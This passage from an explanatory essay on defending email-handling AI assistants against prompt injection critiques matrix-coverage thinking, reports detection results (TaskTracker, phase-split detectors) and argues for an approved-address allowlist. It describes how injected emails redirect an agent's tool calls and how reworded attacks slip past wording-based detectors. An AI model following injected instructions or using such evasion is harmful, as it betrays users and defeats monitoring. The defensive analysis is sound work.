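A second failure is to treat coverage of a matrix as protection. Many security teams colour each ATT&CK technique green if they have a detection rule for it. Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, compared the rules from three commercial products and one public collection. They examined 37 specific threats for which at least two products had rules, and found that products covering the same technique didn't consistently cover the same threats. They also found that many techniques can't be turned into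 detection rules, so a completely green matrix would be suspicious.

A green box also doesn't show how good the rule behind it is. Feffer separates a signal's robustness (how hard it is for an attacker to avoid) from its precision (how well it distinguishes attacks from normal activity). A rule that looks for one known attacker's address would be precise, but the attacker could avoid it by opening a new account. Flagging every email sent after a supplier lookup would be hard to avoid, but it would flag much of the clerk's ordinary work.

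The ATLAS matrix can be out of date. MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw found new techniques, according to the title of a post listed by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, MITRE's research centre. Even if a company had coloured every box green the week before, its matrix would not have included these techniques.

The third failure is to prepare only for attacks that have already been seen. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, trained detectors on emails from the competition's first phase and tested them on the second, for which the organisers had blocked close copies of earlier attacks. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught and is 1 for a perfect detector. Detectors predicting whether an email would trigger the tool scored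 0.527 when the data was mixed at random but 0.077 when it was split by phase.

By contrast, the first version of TaskTracker caught 76% of the attacks in the competition's first phase and 90% in the second, while the original text classifier fell from 60% to 43%. New wording may be enough to fool a detector that relies on wording, whereas TaskTracker measures how the text affects the model.

The evidence for Hashmi and colleagues' conclusion that later steps are easier to predict is weaker than it seems. They base it on their score for predicting whether a tool call had the correct address, which stayed at 0.939 in the second phase. But about 84% of tool calls in the first phase had the correct address, so always predicting "correct" would have scored about 0.91. On a measure that doesn't reward this, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, address predictions scored 0.625 and tool call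 predictions scored 0.704.

A better reason to put a control at the last step is that the firm doesn't have to predict anything there. It can compare the address with its approved list. The list won't stop a message to a hijacked supplier, but it won't become less effective when attackers change how they word their emails.

The firm should keep its list of struck-out steps and the reason for each, because its system will change. If the vendor updates the assistant to display images, EchoLeak's last three steps may become possible again, and a list of approved email addresses would not stop them.
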